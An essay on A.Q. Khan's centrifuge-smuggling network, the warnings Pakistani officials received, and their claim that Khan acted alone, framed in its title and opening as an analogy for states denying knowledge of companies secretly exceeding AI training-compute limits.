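# Pakistan's Denial of the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Network and What It Implies for Covert AI Training by Companies

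## The Khan network, the laboratory behind it and its customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who ran his country's main uranium enrichment laboratory from 1976 until 2001. From the 1980s until 2003 he also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with the help of businessmen and engineers on several continents. He confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards, as Yourish and D'Souza reported in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Khan took all the blame in his confession, which he later retracted. Pakistan's official position is that he and a few subordinates acted without the knowledge of the government or the army.

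If states agreed to limit the computation used to train any one AI model and a company secretly exceeded the limit, the company's home state could say it had known nothing. Pakistan said the same about the head of one of its own laboratories, in a field that already had a treaty and inspectors, and a good deal of evidence about the case has come out since.

### What a centrifuge does

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that splits easily and keeps a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to under 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for a typical bomb.

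A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes using the small difference in weight between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Chemists first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which is fed into a thin upright cylinder, the rotor, spinning in a vacuum at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, and a tube draws it off to the next machine. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operator enriches the uranium.

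Pakistan built two early centrifuge models in large numbers. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, while the P-2 has one of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that lets it spin faster and enrich more. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that 500 P-1 machines would yield about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, a country needs about 2,000 of them to make enough for one bomb a year.

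The physics was no great secret by the 1970s, but building the machines was hard and still is. A rotor spins at close to the speed at which its metal would fail, and a slight imbalance can wreck it. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly a hundred different components in each centrifuge, so an order for 10,000 machines means about a million precision parts. A newcomer therefore needs drawings with exact tolerances, the right metals and machine tools, and firms that will sell them without asking much about their use, and a list of such firms is worth money by itself.

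Two of Khan's customers, Iran and Libya, show how much the hardware mattered. Iran had drawings and sample parts from 1987, yet it told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was still struggling to make reliable P-1 centrifuges during the 1990s, according to the agency's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Libya worked on centrifuges with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 but never got one to run. The IAEA's report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), dates Libya's first successful test to 2000, three years after Khan's network had delivered assembled machines.

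### A laboratory of his own

Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands, where from 1972 he worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm that served Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs so closely that, according to Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a talk by the journalist Gordon Corera, the British inspector Trevor Edwards recognised Iran's centrifuges, down to the millimetre, as models he remembered from Urenco nearly thirty years earlier.

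India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. A.Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Bhutto had already told Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), the chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, to work towards a bomb. According to *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012), A.Q. Khan's first task was to collect useful plans for making centrifuges while he was still in Europe. So he began his career in secret nuclear trade on instructions from his government, which bears on what that government could later have expected of him.

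He came home at the end of 1975 and joined the Commission's enrichment project, but Krepon writes that he found it difficult to work under Munir Khan or anybody else. In July 1976 Bhutto took the project away from the Commission and gave it to A.Q. Khan as a separate organisation, under the army's Corps of Engineers. The engineers picked a remote site at Kahuta, not far from Islamabad. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, the army chief who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, later renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).

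KRL and the Commission competed from then on. Khan's laboratory worked on enriched uranium and liquid-fuelled missiles, while the Commission pursued plutonium and solid-fuelled ones, and Zia played the two directors against each other. The rivalry peaked in May 1998, when India tested again and Pakistan had to choose a team for its first tests. Krepon retells the story from *Eating Grass*, a history of the Pakistani bomb by Feroz Hassan Khan. A.Q. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister mocking the Commission's people as "carpenters and blacksmiths" and asked to lead a joint team. The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, gave the job to the Commission. After loud protests, Karamat let A.Q. Khan and a few colleagues attend.

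Some of this history supports the official account. Khan had his own site and direct access to the prime minister, and few officials would have wanted to challenge a national hero, so the Commission could easily have been unaware of what he did. The army is less likely to have been unaware, since it had built his site and its chief was settling his disputes as late as 1998.

### From buying to selling

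Pakistan could not buy an enrichment plant openly, so KRL bought one in pieces. Documents from 1978 and 1979 in the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of Pakistan's Secret Nuclear Program* show that American officials had noticed, and cite Khan's lead role in what they call "shopping expeditions". When Western export officers grew more watchful, KRL hid its orders for banned centrifuge parts inside larger "junk" orders. *The A.Q. Khan network*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk blog posts, describes this tactic, which the journalist Mark Hibbs uncovered.

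According to Albright and Hinderstein, Khan and his associates slowly expanded this purchasing network, which dated from the 1970s, until it was also exporting, partly for profit and partly to give their foreign collaborators more work. They also cite pan-Islamic feeling and Khan's contempt for Western controls on nuclear technology as motives.

The fullest early description of the people involved comes from Malaysia, where the network had parts made. Much of the information in a press release by the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) came from Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai. Tahir had taken over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. Through that work he met Khan, and then the European middlemen who had been supplying Khan with centrifuge parts. Some of them had known Khan since his years in the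 Netherlands. The release lists, among others, the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, the Germans Heinz Mebus and Gotthard Lerch, and the Briton Peter Griffin.

Tahir said that his part in the exports began in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases that were taken to the apartment Khan used on his visits to Dubai.

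Later orders were far too large to fill with surplus machines. For Libya the network hired workshops in several countries, each for the parts that suited its equipment, and sent the goods through Dubai under false papers. Many of the suppliers did not know what they were making. Staff at SCOPE, a Malaysian company that made 14 types of component, believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant there, Tinner's son Urs, took back his drawings whenever a part was finished. In South Africa, police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found the pipework and steel frame of a two-storey system for 1,000 centrifuges, packed in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The IAEA counted 13 countries, including Pakistan, from which companies or people had supplied Libya's larger order.

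The Malaysian police described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy and no head. That description may be unreliable, because Tahir was in trouble and had reason to play down any chain of command, and the police were eager to show that a Malaysian company had acted in good faith. That same month, US President George W. Bush called Khan the network's "leading scientific mind as well as its primary salesman". The evidence fits a position between these two accounts. The workshops and middlemen ran their own businesses and kept their own profits, but the designs came from Khan, and the Libyans and Iranians knew they were his.

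### What each customer got

The 1987 offer to Iran indicates what the network had for sale. It survives as one handwritten page, which Iran showed to inspectors in 2005. The page lists a disassembled sample centrifuge with its drawings, plans for a "complete plant" and materials for 2,000 machines, according to the IAEA (2006). Iran said it took only part of this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) dates the main deliveries to Iran. Albright and Hinderstein give the best overview of the network's dealings with North Korea, and Khan added a date in an Associated Press interview, reported in Ahmad's *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery* (2008). Captured Iraqi papers record the offer to Iraq (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group*, 1990).

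| Country | Dates | Received or offered | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | P-1 drawings and sample parts | IAEA report of 2004 |
| Iran | 1994–96 | A second set of P-1 drawings, parts for 500 machines, P-2 drawings | IAEA report of 2004 |
| North Korea | 1990s to early 2000s; Khan dated one shipment to 2000 | Centrifuge designs, a few sample machines, lists of suppliers | Albright and Hinderstein; Ahmad |
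| Libya | 1984 | Offer of centrifuge technology, which Libya declined | IAEA report of 2008 |
| Libya | 1991–2003 | P-1 designs, then 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more; two P-2 machines and parts towards an order for 10,000; uranium hexafluoride; papers on bomb design | IAEA report of 2008 |
| Iraq | October 1990 | Offer of bomb designs, and of equipment through a company in Dubai; no known delivery | Wilson Center Digital Archive |

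Some rows have stronger evidence than others. IAEA inspectors questioned the Iranians, the Libyans and some of the middlemen, and could check their stories against equipment and shipping papers. Albright and Hinderstein inferred the North Korea row, because North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme at the time and Pakistan disclosed little. They also mention offers to Syria and to Egypt, which is believed to have refused. The analyst Joshua Pollack has argued that India was a fourth customer, a claim that Arms Control Wonk's collection also covers.

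The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of what Iran got between 1994 and 1996. Libya had been unable to take delivery after the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on it in 1992, and much of its equipment sat in Dubai. The parts that reached Iran were poor, so the network gave Iran the P-2 drawings in 1996 as compensation. If the agency is right, a good part of the Iranian consignment was already outside Pakistan, whereas Tahir's two containers came from Pakistan. Pakistani officials had less chance to notice the goods shipped from Dubai, because those did not pass through Pakistani customs on their way to Iran.

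### The treaty Pakistan never joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main international agreement on nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries to build them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire such weapons. They also accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which inspects and keeps accounts to check that none of it goes into weapons. A member may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it does so openly.

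Libya is an example of a member that broke these rules. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981 but declared only 1,000, leaving the rest out of the inspectors' accounts.

Iran, Iraq and Libya all belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Khan or his agents dealt with them. North Korea had joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Pakistan never joined, so it had not made the commitments that the network's customers were breaking. IAEA inspectors could visit a few foreign-supplied reactors in Pakistan but had no right to enter Kahuta.

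### The leaders and the question

The sales continued under several Pakistani governments. Zia was in power in 1987, when Iran made its first purchase, and died in August 1988. General Mirza Aslam Beg then led the army until 1991. Benazir Bhutto, the daughter of the prime minister who had given Khan his laboratory, was prime minister from 1988 to 1990 and again from 1993 to 1996, which covers most of the second round of deliveries to Iran. Karamat commanded the army from 1996 to 1998. Musharraf succeeded him, seized power in October 1999, and was in charge while Libya's largest order was under way. Counting two generals who held the post between Beg and Karamat, six army chiefs served between the first Iranian deal and the end of 2003, and a blanket denial must be true of all six.

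Nobody disputes that Khan had help. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told reporters the day after the confession that "Dr. Khan was not working alone". That would be true even if every official in Islamabad had known nothing, since Tahir, the Tinners and the workshops were all part of the network. People still dispute whether anyone with authority over KRL knew that its director was selling centrifuges, and whether any of them approved.

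## Warnings and denials before 2003

Pakistani officials began to hear of trouble at KRL in the late 1980s, but only a warning about sales abroad would rule out their claim that they didn't know Khan was selling centrifuges to other countries. Khan grew rich on a government salary, so a report about his houses or bank accounts pointed to corruption. He also spent his working life dealing with smugglers on Pakistan's behalf, so a report that he had met shady people in Dubai might only have described his job. An official who had heard only such reports could honestly deny knowing about the sales.

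Most of the evidence comes from people with something to defend. Musharraf gave his account in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006). The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, relied a good deal on Pakistani officials for its 2007 dossier on the network. The blogger Muhammad Tahir reposted two of the dossier's chapters in 2009, as *end of aq network* and *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*. Pakistani officials had reason to appear vigilant while insisting that they never knew about the exports. Their statements are most credible where they admit to having heard about sales abroad, because that admission hurts them.

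### Iran's requests

Iran asked the Pakistani government for nuclear technology around the time it turned to Khan. According to aides cited by the IISS, Zia told the heads of his nuclear programme to "play around" with the Iranians and give them nothing substantial. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation, which included training for at least six Iranians in Pakistan.

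As army chief, Beg wanted to go much further. Two American officials, Ambassador Robert Oakley and Assistant Secretary of Defense Henry Rowen, said that he had threatened to share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States stopped selling Pakistan weapons. Two anonymous former officials in Pakistan said that Iran's president, Hashemi Rafsanjani, asked Benazir Bhutto in 1989 to approve a weapons technology deal that Beg had started, and that she refused. Beg denies authorising any transfer and says that the Iranians approached Bhutto. By several accounts, Beg's successor agreed in 1991 to trade weapons technology for Iranian oil. Oakley said that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan then told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not go through with the deal.

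These conversations all concerned a deal between governments, and the IISS found no evidence that anyone clearly ordered Khan to supply Iran. The conversations do not show that Bhutto or Sharif knew what Khan's agents had sold in Dubai in 1987. But if these accounts are right, a president, two prime ministers and the army's leaders all knew that Iran was trying to buy. They had good reason to ask where else in Pakistan the Iranians might go after being turned down.

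### Inquiries into Khan, 1989 to 1998

The Directorate of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main intelligence service, took an interest in A.Q. Khan from the 1980s. Pakistani officials say its orders were only to protect the nuclear programme from foreign spies, so it did not look for exports. In 1989, according to the IISS, the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to keep clear of the ISI.

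He may have condoned the exports. He may also have feared that an intelligence service would expose KRL's black-market purchases, which he had secretly helped to finance as finance minister. That fear is enough to explain what he did, and the ISI's report is as consistent with buying as with selling. But the network had made its first sale to Iran in Dubai two years earlier, and an investigator who followed those meetings might have discovered it.

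Foreign complaints in these years also tended to be about Pakistan's buying. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Michael Armacost, a senior US diplomat, told Zia in 1987 that Washington had alerted Pakistan to an urgent problem, an American customs investigation of one of its purchasing agents. Zia could learn from such a warning that his buyers were getting caught, but he already knew that he had buyers.

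Inside Pakistan, scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission repeatedly told the government that Khan would cause a huge embarrassment unless somebody examined his accounts and foreign dealings. Officials attributed the warnings to rivalry between the Commission and Khan's laboratory, KRL. In 1996 Karamat, the army chief, ordered an audit of both. Unlike the Commission, which was used to audits, KRL had never had one like it, and Khan and his supporters resisted. The politicians soon dropped the matter, probably because they feared publicity for a weapons programme that was still secret. Two years later, under heavy American pressure, Sharif ordered another audit and told the ISI to re-examine Khan's suspicious transactions. The ISI collected hundreds of pages on his property and bank accounts, but the government again did little.

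Both audits were about money. As the IISS describes them, they gave Karamat and Sharif strong grounds for thinking Khan corrupt, but nobody seems to have asked whether some of the money came from foreign customers. There was reason to ask, since a man who controls a stock of centrifuges and has unexplained foreign income might be selling them.

Few people were in a position to ask it. From 1993 KRL reported to an army general responsible for combat development, but the officers who handled nuclear matters under him had no legal authority to audit the laboratory or question its activities. KRL's guards answered to Khan. An official who briefed journalists in February 2004 called KRL's security a one-man show under a brigadier who reported only to Khan, and said that even ISI officers could not enter, according to Dawn's *Re-imposition of sanctions feared*. Benazir Bhutto partly supported this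 when she told reporters that the ISI "was kept out of it" under her father's government and Zia's. At the same press conference, she dropped her earlier claim that she had herself been kept in the dark about the programme.

### The offer to Iraq

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and directed UN inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found thousands of documents from Iraq's weapons programmes. In a memo from October 1990, an Iraqi intelligence officer described an offer from A.Q. Khan, made through an intermediary, of bomb designs and help with enrichment. The intermediary wanted $5 million in advance and a ten per cent commission on everything Iraq bought (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004, *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*).

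A larger price became public only when Albright published more documents in a book. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) quotes a letter attributed to one of Khan's business associates. The writer said that Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get the bomb, and that Iraq could have one in about three years for about $150 million. He added that two or three Pakistani scientists could be persuaded to resign and join the work in Iraq.

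The Iraqis suspected a trap. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran their bomb programme, wrote that they had ignored such proposals in the past because hostile parties used them for entrapment, according to the translation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. His staff still asked for a sample of the design and its calculations. Laufer wrote in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) that Iraq was believed to have turned the offer down. The reply, published in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010), fits better with cautious interest. The Gulf War began three months later, and Iraqi scientists told inspectors that no sample arrived.

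Two details make this look like a private sale. A government that had decided to help Iraq could have sent its scientists without persuading them to resign. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB* reports that the middleman, Malik Zahid, claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother. Nothing in the Iraqi papers shows that anyone in Islamabad knew about the offer in 1990.

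Pakistan's government learned of the accusation later in the decade, when the IAEA raised it with Pakistani officials as well as with Iraq. When journalists asked, the government and Khan both vehemently denied making any such offer. The inquiry stalled because everyone involved was dead or refused an interview, and it was still unresolved when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The IISS reports that IAEA officials were nonetheless fully convinced that the offer was genuine.

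Pakistani officials now had a specific accusation, backed by a document, that the head of KRL had tried to sell a bomb design to another country. They could fairly reply that a swindler might have used Khan's name. But the accusation came from an international agency with no stake in the quarrel between KRL and the Commission, so they could not dismiss it as professional jealousy. It appears to be the earliest warning about Khan himself that clearly concerned sales abroad.

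### North Korea

Khan had an official reason to deal with North Korea. Pakistan was buying No-dong missiles from Pyongyang, and KRL used them as the basis for its own Ghauri missile, first tested in April 1998. Flights and visits between the two countries were therefore routine, and centrifuges could travel with missile parts without attracting much notice.

Foreign governments began asking about Khan's links to North Korea in 1998. After North Korea fired a long-range missile that August, visiting American and Japanese officials demanded to know whether Khan had passed technology to the North Koreans, and raised the possibility that it was nuclear. Washington asked Pakistan to monitor his foreign activities. Pakistani officials told the IISS that, for political reasons, nobody could question him directly. An unnamed official confirms in Arab News' *Govt Was Tipped of Qadeer's Activities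 in '98* that the government had information about Khan by 1998.

Musharraf became army chief in October 1998. Early the next year, by his own account, he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL and visiting the plant. Musharraf and two others, the chief of the general staff and the head of the ISI, called Khan in. Khan denied it, and Musharraf writes that no more reports came but that they "remained apprehensive".

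No other warning undermines the claim of ignorance as much. It concerned centrifuges, named a foreign customer, and reached Musharraf, then head of the army, who says he took it seriously. Mishra reports that General Khalid Kidwai, who later ran the nuclear programme's secretariat, said senior commanders knew nothing about Khan's nuclear dealings with North Korea until 2000. Musharraf's memoir contradicts this, placing the warning about a year earlier. Musharraf's best defence is that a report is not proof and that Khan had denied it. But three of the most powerful men in Pakistan had just heard that foreigners were touring the country's most secret plant, and they did not pursue the matter further.

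Some of the warning signs appeared in print. Laufer lists a government advertisement, which he dates to 1999, setting out procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. KRL also had a sales brochure whose cover bore a seal reading "Government of Pakistan", which Sanger and Broad (2004), in *From Rogue Nuclear Programs, Web of Trails Leads to Pakistan*, called a most conspicuous piece of evidence. The seal proves little about government approval, because KRL was a state laboratory and Khan could print what he liked. The advertisement is harder to dismiss, because the government itself published procedures for exporting centrifuges and Pakistan later said no official knew they were leaving the country.

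### The National Command Authority

Until 1999 almost nobody supervised the laboratories. Soon after becoming army chief, Musharraf proposed a new command to Sharif. Sharif did not approve it, so Musharraf set up a small version inside army headquarters. After his coup, he made the system official in February 2000.

The National Command Authority was the top body, and its members, who included the president, the prime minister, senior ministers, the military chiefs and senior scientists, decided nuclear policy. Under it, an army general ran a secretariat called the Strategic Plans Division, which took over the laboratories' finances and security. Separate commands in the army, navy and air force would handle the weapons in the field. Khan now had to report his foreign trips and their purpose.

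Musharraf attributes the change to poor coordination between the laboratories, but one of the officials quoted by Arab News said concerns about Khan had prompted it. If so, the government was worried enough about its chief enrichment scientist by early 2000 to redesign oversight of the whole programme.

The new body could, at least in principle, control what happened in Pakistan. It could read KRL's accounts, replace its guards and stop an aircraft. It had no control over the workshops and warehouses abroad, where much of the business had moved by then. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges in September 2000, seven months after the Authority began work. Control was weak even within Pakistan. Musharraf says that Khan visited countries he had not listed, and that the new controls would never work properly while Khan ran KRL.

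Later in 2000 an informant told the authorities that an aircraft going to North Korea to collect missiles would also carry "irregular" cargo for Khan. Agents searched the plane before take-off and found nothing. Musharraf learned afterwards that someone had tipped off Khan's people, who then left the cargo behind. According to the IISS, the United States had also passed on intelligence that year about centrifuge transfers to North Korea, reportedly including photographs.

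American envoys also told Pakistani officials in person that someone was marketing KRL's secrets abroad, but they did not name Khan for fear of weakening Musharraf. According to Dawn, Robert Einhorn, an assistant secretary of state, was blunter with the general in charge of the nuclear force: "Either you are not on top of this or you are complicit."

### The corruption dossier and the Zahedan flight

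After President Bill Clinton visited Islamabad in March 2000, Pakistani intelligence investigated Khan again and wrote a secret 120-page report. The investigators listed $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. They also found that he had taken large kickbacks on purchases of nuclear equipment and owned seven houses in the richest parts of Islamabad, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *Pakistan had case against scientist*. A former case manager at the National Accountability Bureau, the anti-corruption agency, said that the government shelved the case because Khan was a national hero. Prosecutors would also have had to expose nuclear secrets, and possibly past or serving officials.

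The dossier showed corruption in purchasing, so Musharraf's officials could have read it and still not known of any exports. But it weakens the idea that they could not investigate Khan, since they had just done so in detail. They chose not to use the result.

In the autumn of 2000 Khan asked for clearance for a chartered cargo flight from a third country to Islamabad that would refuel in both directions at Zahedan, an Iranian city near the border known for smuggling. Musharraf has given two versions of what followed. In a documentary interview that Dawn reported in April 2006, he said that Khan refused to discuss the flight because it was very secret, and recalled answering, "You want to keep a secret from me?" In the memoir, published that September, he wrote that he was told the aircraft was carrying artillery ammunition. He approved the ammunition but refused the stops in Iran, and the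 aircraft never came. Both versions could be true if someone other than Khan told him about the ammunition.

Secret purchasing for Pakistan doesn't explain this episode well, because a supplier's aircraft on its way to Islamabad had no obvious need to land in Iran twice. Musharraf concluded that the ammunition was probably a cover for something else. Nobody saw the cargo, so the episode doesn't prove a sale, but by his own account Musharraf now suspected Khan over both Iran and North Korea.

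### Khan's removal

Musharraf decided in 2000 not to renew Khan's contract, and Khan left KRL on 30 March 2001. To the public, this looked like a reorganisation. Physics Today's *Pakistan Reshuffles Weapons Program* (2001) reported that Khan and Ishfaq Ahmed, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had both become advisers with cabinet rank. Khan complained that he had been mistreated, and Musharraf praised him in a speech. Musharraf admits in his memoir that Ahmed's retirement was meant to stop people thinking he had singled Khan out.

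Other reasons for Khan's removal came out later. Kampani's *Nuclear Watch—Pakistan*, a commentary from the early weeks of the scandal, attributes it to the scientists' public feuding and to specific American complaints about KRL's exports. Two senior intelligence officials said it followed a secret anti-corruption report of a $40 million fortune, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Head of Pakistan nuke program paid for loyalty*. In 2006 Musharraf said that incidents such as the Zahedan flight had given him "very concrete suspicions". All of these may have played a part, but Musharraf's explanation is the most damaging to him, because it means he removed Khan partly for suspected exports and then praised him.

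He also did little to find out what Khan had already sold or to watch him afterwards. Khan travelled to Mali in 2002 with several senior KRL staff. In the three years after his retirement he went to Dubai 41 times, according to the official who briefed journalists in 2004. The government restricted his movements only after hearing that American or Israeli agents might seize him.

### The press reports of October 2002

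Outsiders could see very little of this at the time. The table gives the date by which each warning was public.

| Warning | What it pointed to | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| ISI report on the Dubai meetings, 1989 | Purchasing, possibly sales abroad | 2007 (IISS) |
| Audits of 1996 and 1998 | Corruption | 2007 (IISS) |
| IAEA questions about Iraq, after 1995 | Sales abroad | Late 1990s; the $150 million price in 2010 (The Day) |
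| North Koreans at KRL, 1999 | Sales abroad | 2006 (Musharraf) |
| The 120-page dossier, 2000 | Corruption | February 2004 (OODA Loop) |
| Search of the aircraft, 2000 | Sales abroad, unproved | February 2004 (Dawn) |
| Zahedan flight, 2000 | Sales abroad, unproved | April 2006 (Dawn) |

In October 2002 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan supplied North Korea with nuclear technology, apparently in exchange for missiles. According to Sanger's *Confronting the Nuclear Threat America Didn't Want to Be True* (2004), Musharraf assured Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, that any such activities were in the past. According to the IISS, he promised that no sensitive technology was changing hands, shortly after Pakistani military aircraft flew to Pyongyang to collect anti-aircraft missiles.

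Musharraf's promise covered only the present, so he could make it without saying whether Khan had sold centrifuges to North Korea in the 1990s. He writes that his government denied the wider allegations in good faith because it had "only suspicions". Gary Samore, who had handled non-proliferation in Clinton's White House, said that the Americans suspected Khan of nuclear trade but did not know that he was Iran's supplier. Musharraf may not have known for certain either, but that does not excuse his flat denial, because he had questioned Khan about North Korean visitors in 1999 and removed him two years later.

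The assurance was wrong about Khan's network. In December 2002 the Malaysian company SCOPE began shipping centrifuge parts to Dubai for Libya, and by August 2003 it had sent four consignments.

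## Pakistan's claim of February 2004 that Khan acted alone

Musharraf insisted in the summer of 2003 that Pakistan had never given Iran nuclear help, before or after he took power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Caught in a Web of Evidence*. On 5 February 2004 he told a press conference that Khan, the former head of Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, had supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years. His government changed its position in steps, as foreigners produced evidence it could not control.

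### Evidence from Iran and Libya

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz, and told the IAEA that it had developed the technology alone from published sources. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the site and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran denied having made any, and in August it said the particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. It therefore had to abandon its claim to have worked alone, and now said that it had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and about 2,000 components from abroad by 1997. On 10 November the IAEA reported that it had learned where the contaminated parts came from.

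Iran also gave the agency a list of middlemen and scientists with links to Khan, diplomats told the Los Angeles Times. Iranian leaders handed Musharraf a list of scientists when he visited Tehran, according to the Pakistani magazine Newsline (2004).

Meanwhile the Americans and British were following the network's shipments to Libya. On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-flagged ship sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. According to the Inspector General of Police, the five containers held centrifuge parts, including 2,208 casings and 4,525 flanges, in wooden boxes with the logo of SCOPE, the Malaysian company. The parts had been made in Malaysia, so they did not show whether officials in Islamabad were involved.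 But Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and it told inspectors more about its suppliers than Iran had.

American intelligence also confronted Musharraf directly. He told CBS News in 2006 that when Washington complained of transfers to North Korea, he used to reply, "Give me evidence. Give me proof." In 2003, while he was visiting the United States, CIA director George Tenet showed him documents that he accepted as proof. Dawn's *No army role in proliferation* (2006) reports that he had rejected the American claims for three years.

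### The questioning of KRL staff

Pakistani investigators began questioning KRL scientists in mid-November 2003, about a week after the IAEA's report. The foreign ministry at first called this a "debriefing" that anyone in a sensitive programme might undergo. On 23 December its spokesman, Masood Khan, said that certain individuals might have acted from "personal ambition or greed" and that Abdul Qadeer Khan was among those being questioned, according to VOA's *Pakistan Denies Authorizing Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Iran* (2003).

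He also said that investigators had reached no final conclusion about the scientists, but that government authorisation was "out of the question". So the government had cleared itself five or six weeks into the inquiry, before deciding whether the suspects had done anything.

Arab News' *Pakistan Frees Three Nuclear Scientists* reports that in January the authorities detained eight more KRL scientists and administrators, including Khan's aide Major Islamul Haq, and that some of the families went to court. On 31 January the National Command Authority dismissed Khan as a government adviser. Officials told reporters the next day that he had at first avoided admitting anything but had signed a 12-page statement after four two-hour sessions. Dawn carried the fullest version of the briefing.

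Some of the dates in the statement look wrong. Khan reportedly said that he began supplying Iran in 1989 and stopped about two years later, but the IAEA had evidence of Pakistani help as late as 1996. He said his dealings with North Korea ended in 1997, but American intelligence officials believed that transfers continued until 2000. The later date mattered to Musharraf because he was army chief by then.

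### The confession and the pardon

Khan spoke in English on state television on 4 February. Khan (2004) said the investigation had established that many of the reported activities took place and that "these were inevitably initiated at my behest". He said that his subordinates had followed his instructions and that the government had never given "any kind of authorization". He asked Pakistanis not to speculate about the affair or politicize it.

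Khan never said what he had sold, to whom or for how much. He described his activities as "based in good faith, but on errors on judgment", although he had sold centrifuges for cash.

Khan had agreed to speak in return for assurances that the government would not prosecute him, according to a cabinet minister and another person involved in the arrangement. PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) cites their accounts from the Washington Post. China Daily's *Pakistan's President pardons disgraced scientist* (2004) cites a Pakistani newspaper, The News, which quoted an official as saying that Khan could live peacefully if he promised not to reveal details in future. His confession is poor evidence that he acted without authorisation, because it cleared the government that was deciding whether to put him on trial. Khan later retracted the confession.

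Musharraf announced the pardon on 5 February, on the cabinet's recommendation. He did not publish its terms, and the Southeast Missourian's *Musharraf pardons nuclear scientist in weapons probe* noted that outsiders did not know whether Khan would have to repay any money. The pardon prevented a trial, in which Khan's lawyers could have called generals as witnesses and questioned the government's documents.

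### Musharraf's case

Musharraf spoke for about two hours at army headquarters in Rawalpindi, mostly in Urdu because, he said, his remarks were mainly for Pakistanis. Dawn published a long report the next day. Viewers on an Indian defence forum translated most of the event in the thread that opens with Umrao (2004), *Pakistan Nuclear Proliferation*. Their version is unofficial and some posters were hostile to Musharraf, but it agrees with Dawn on the main points and includes more of his reasoning.

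Musharraf divided the programme's history at the tests of May 1998. Before then, he said, Pakistan had to hide its work from the world, and the best way was to tell almost nobody. At the start only Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and Khan knew about it, then only General Zia, Khan and a couple of helpers. Between 1988 and 1999 only the president, the army chief and Khan knew about it at any one time. Even the intelligence services were kept out, and Musharraf said he had known nothing about KRL when he was director general of military operations.

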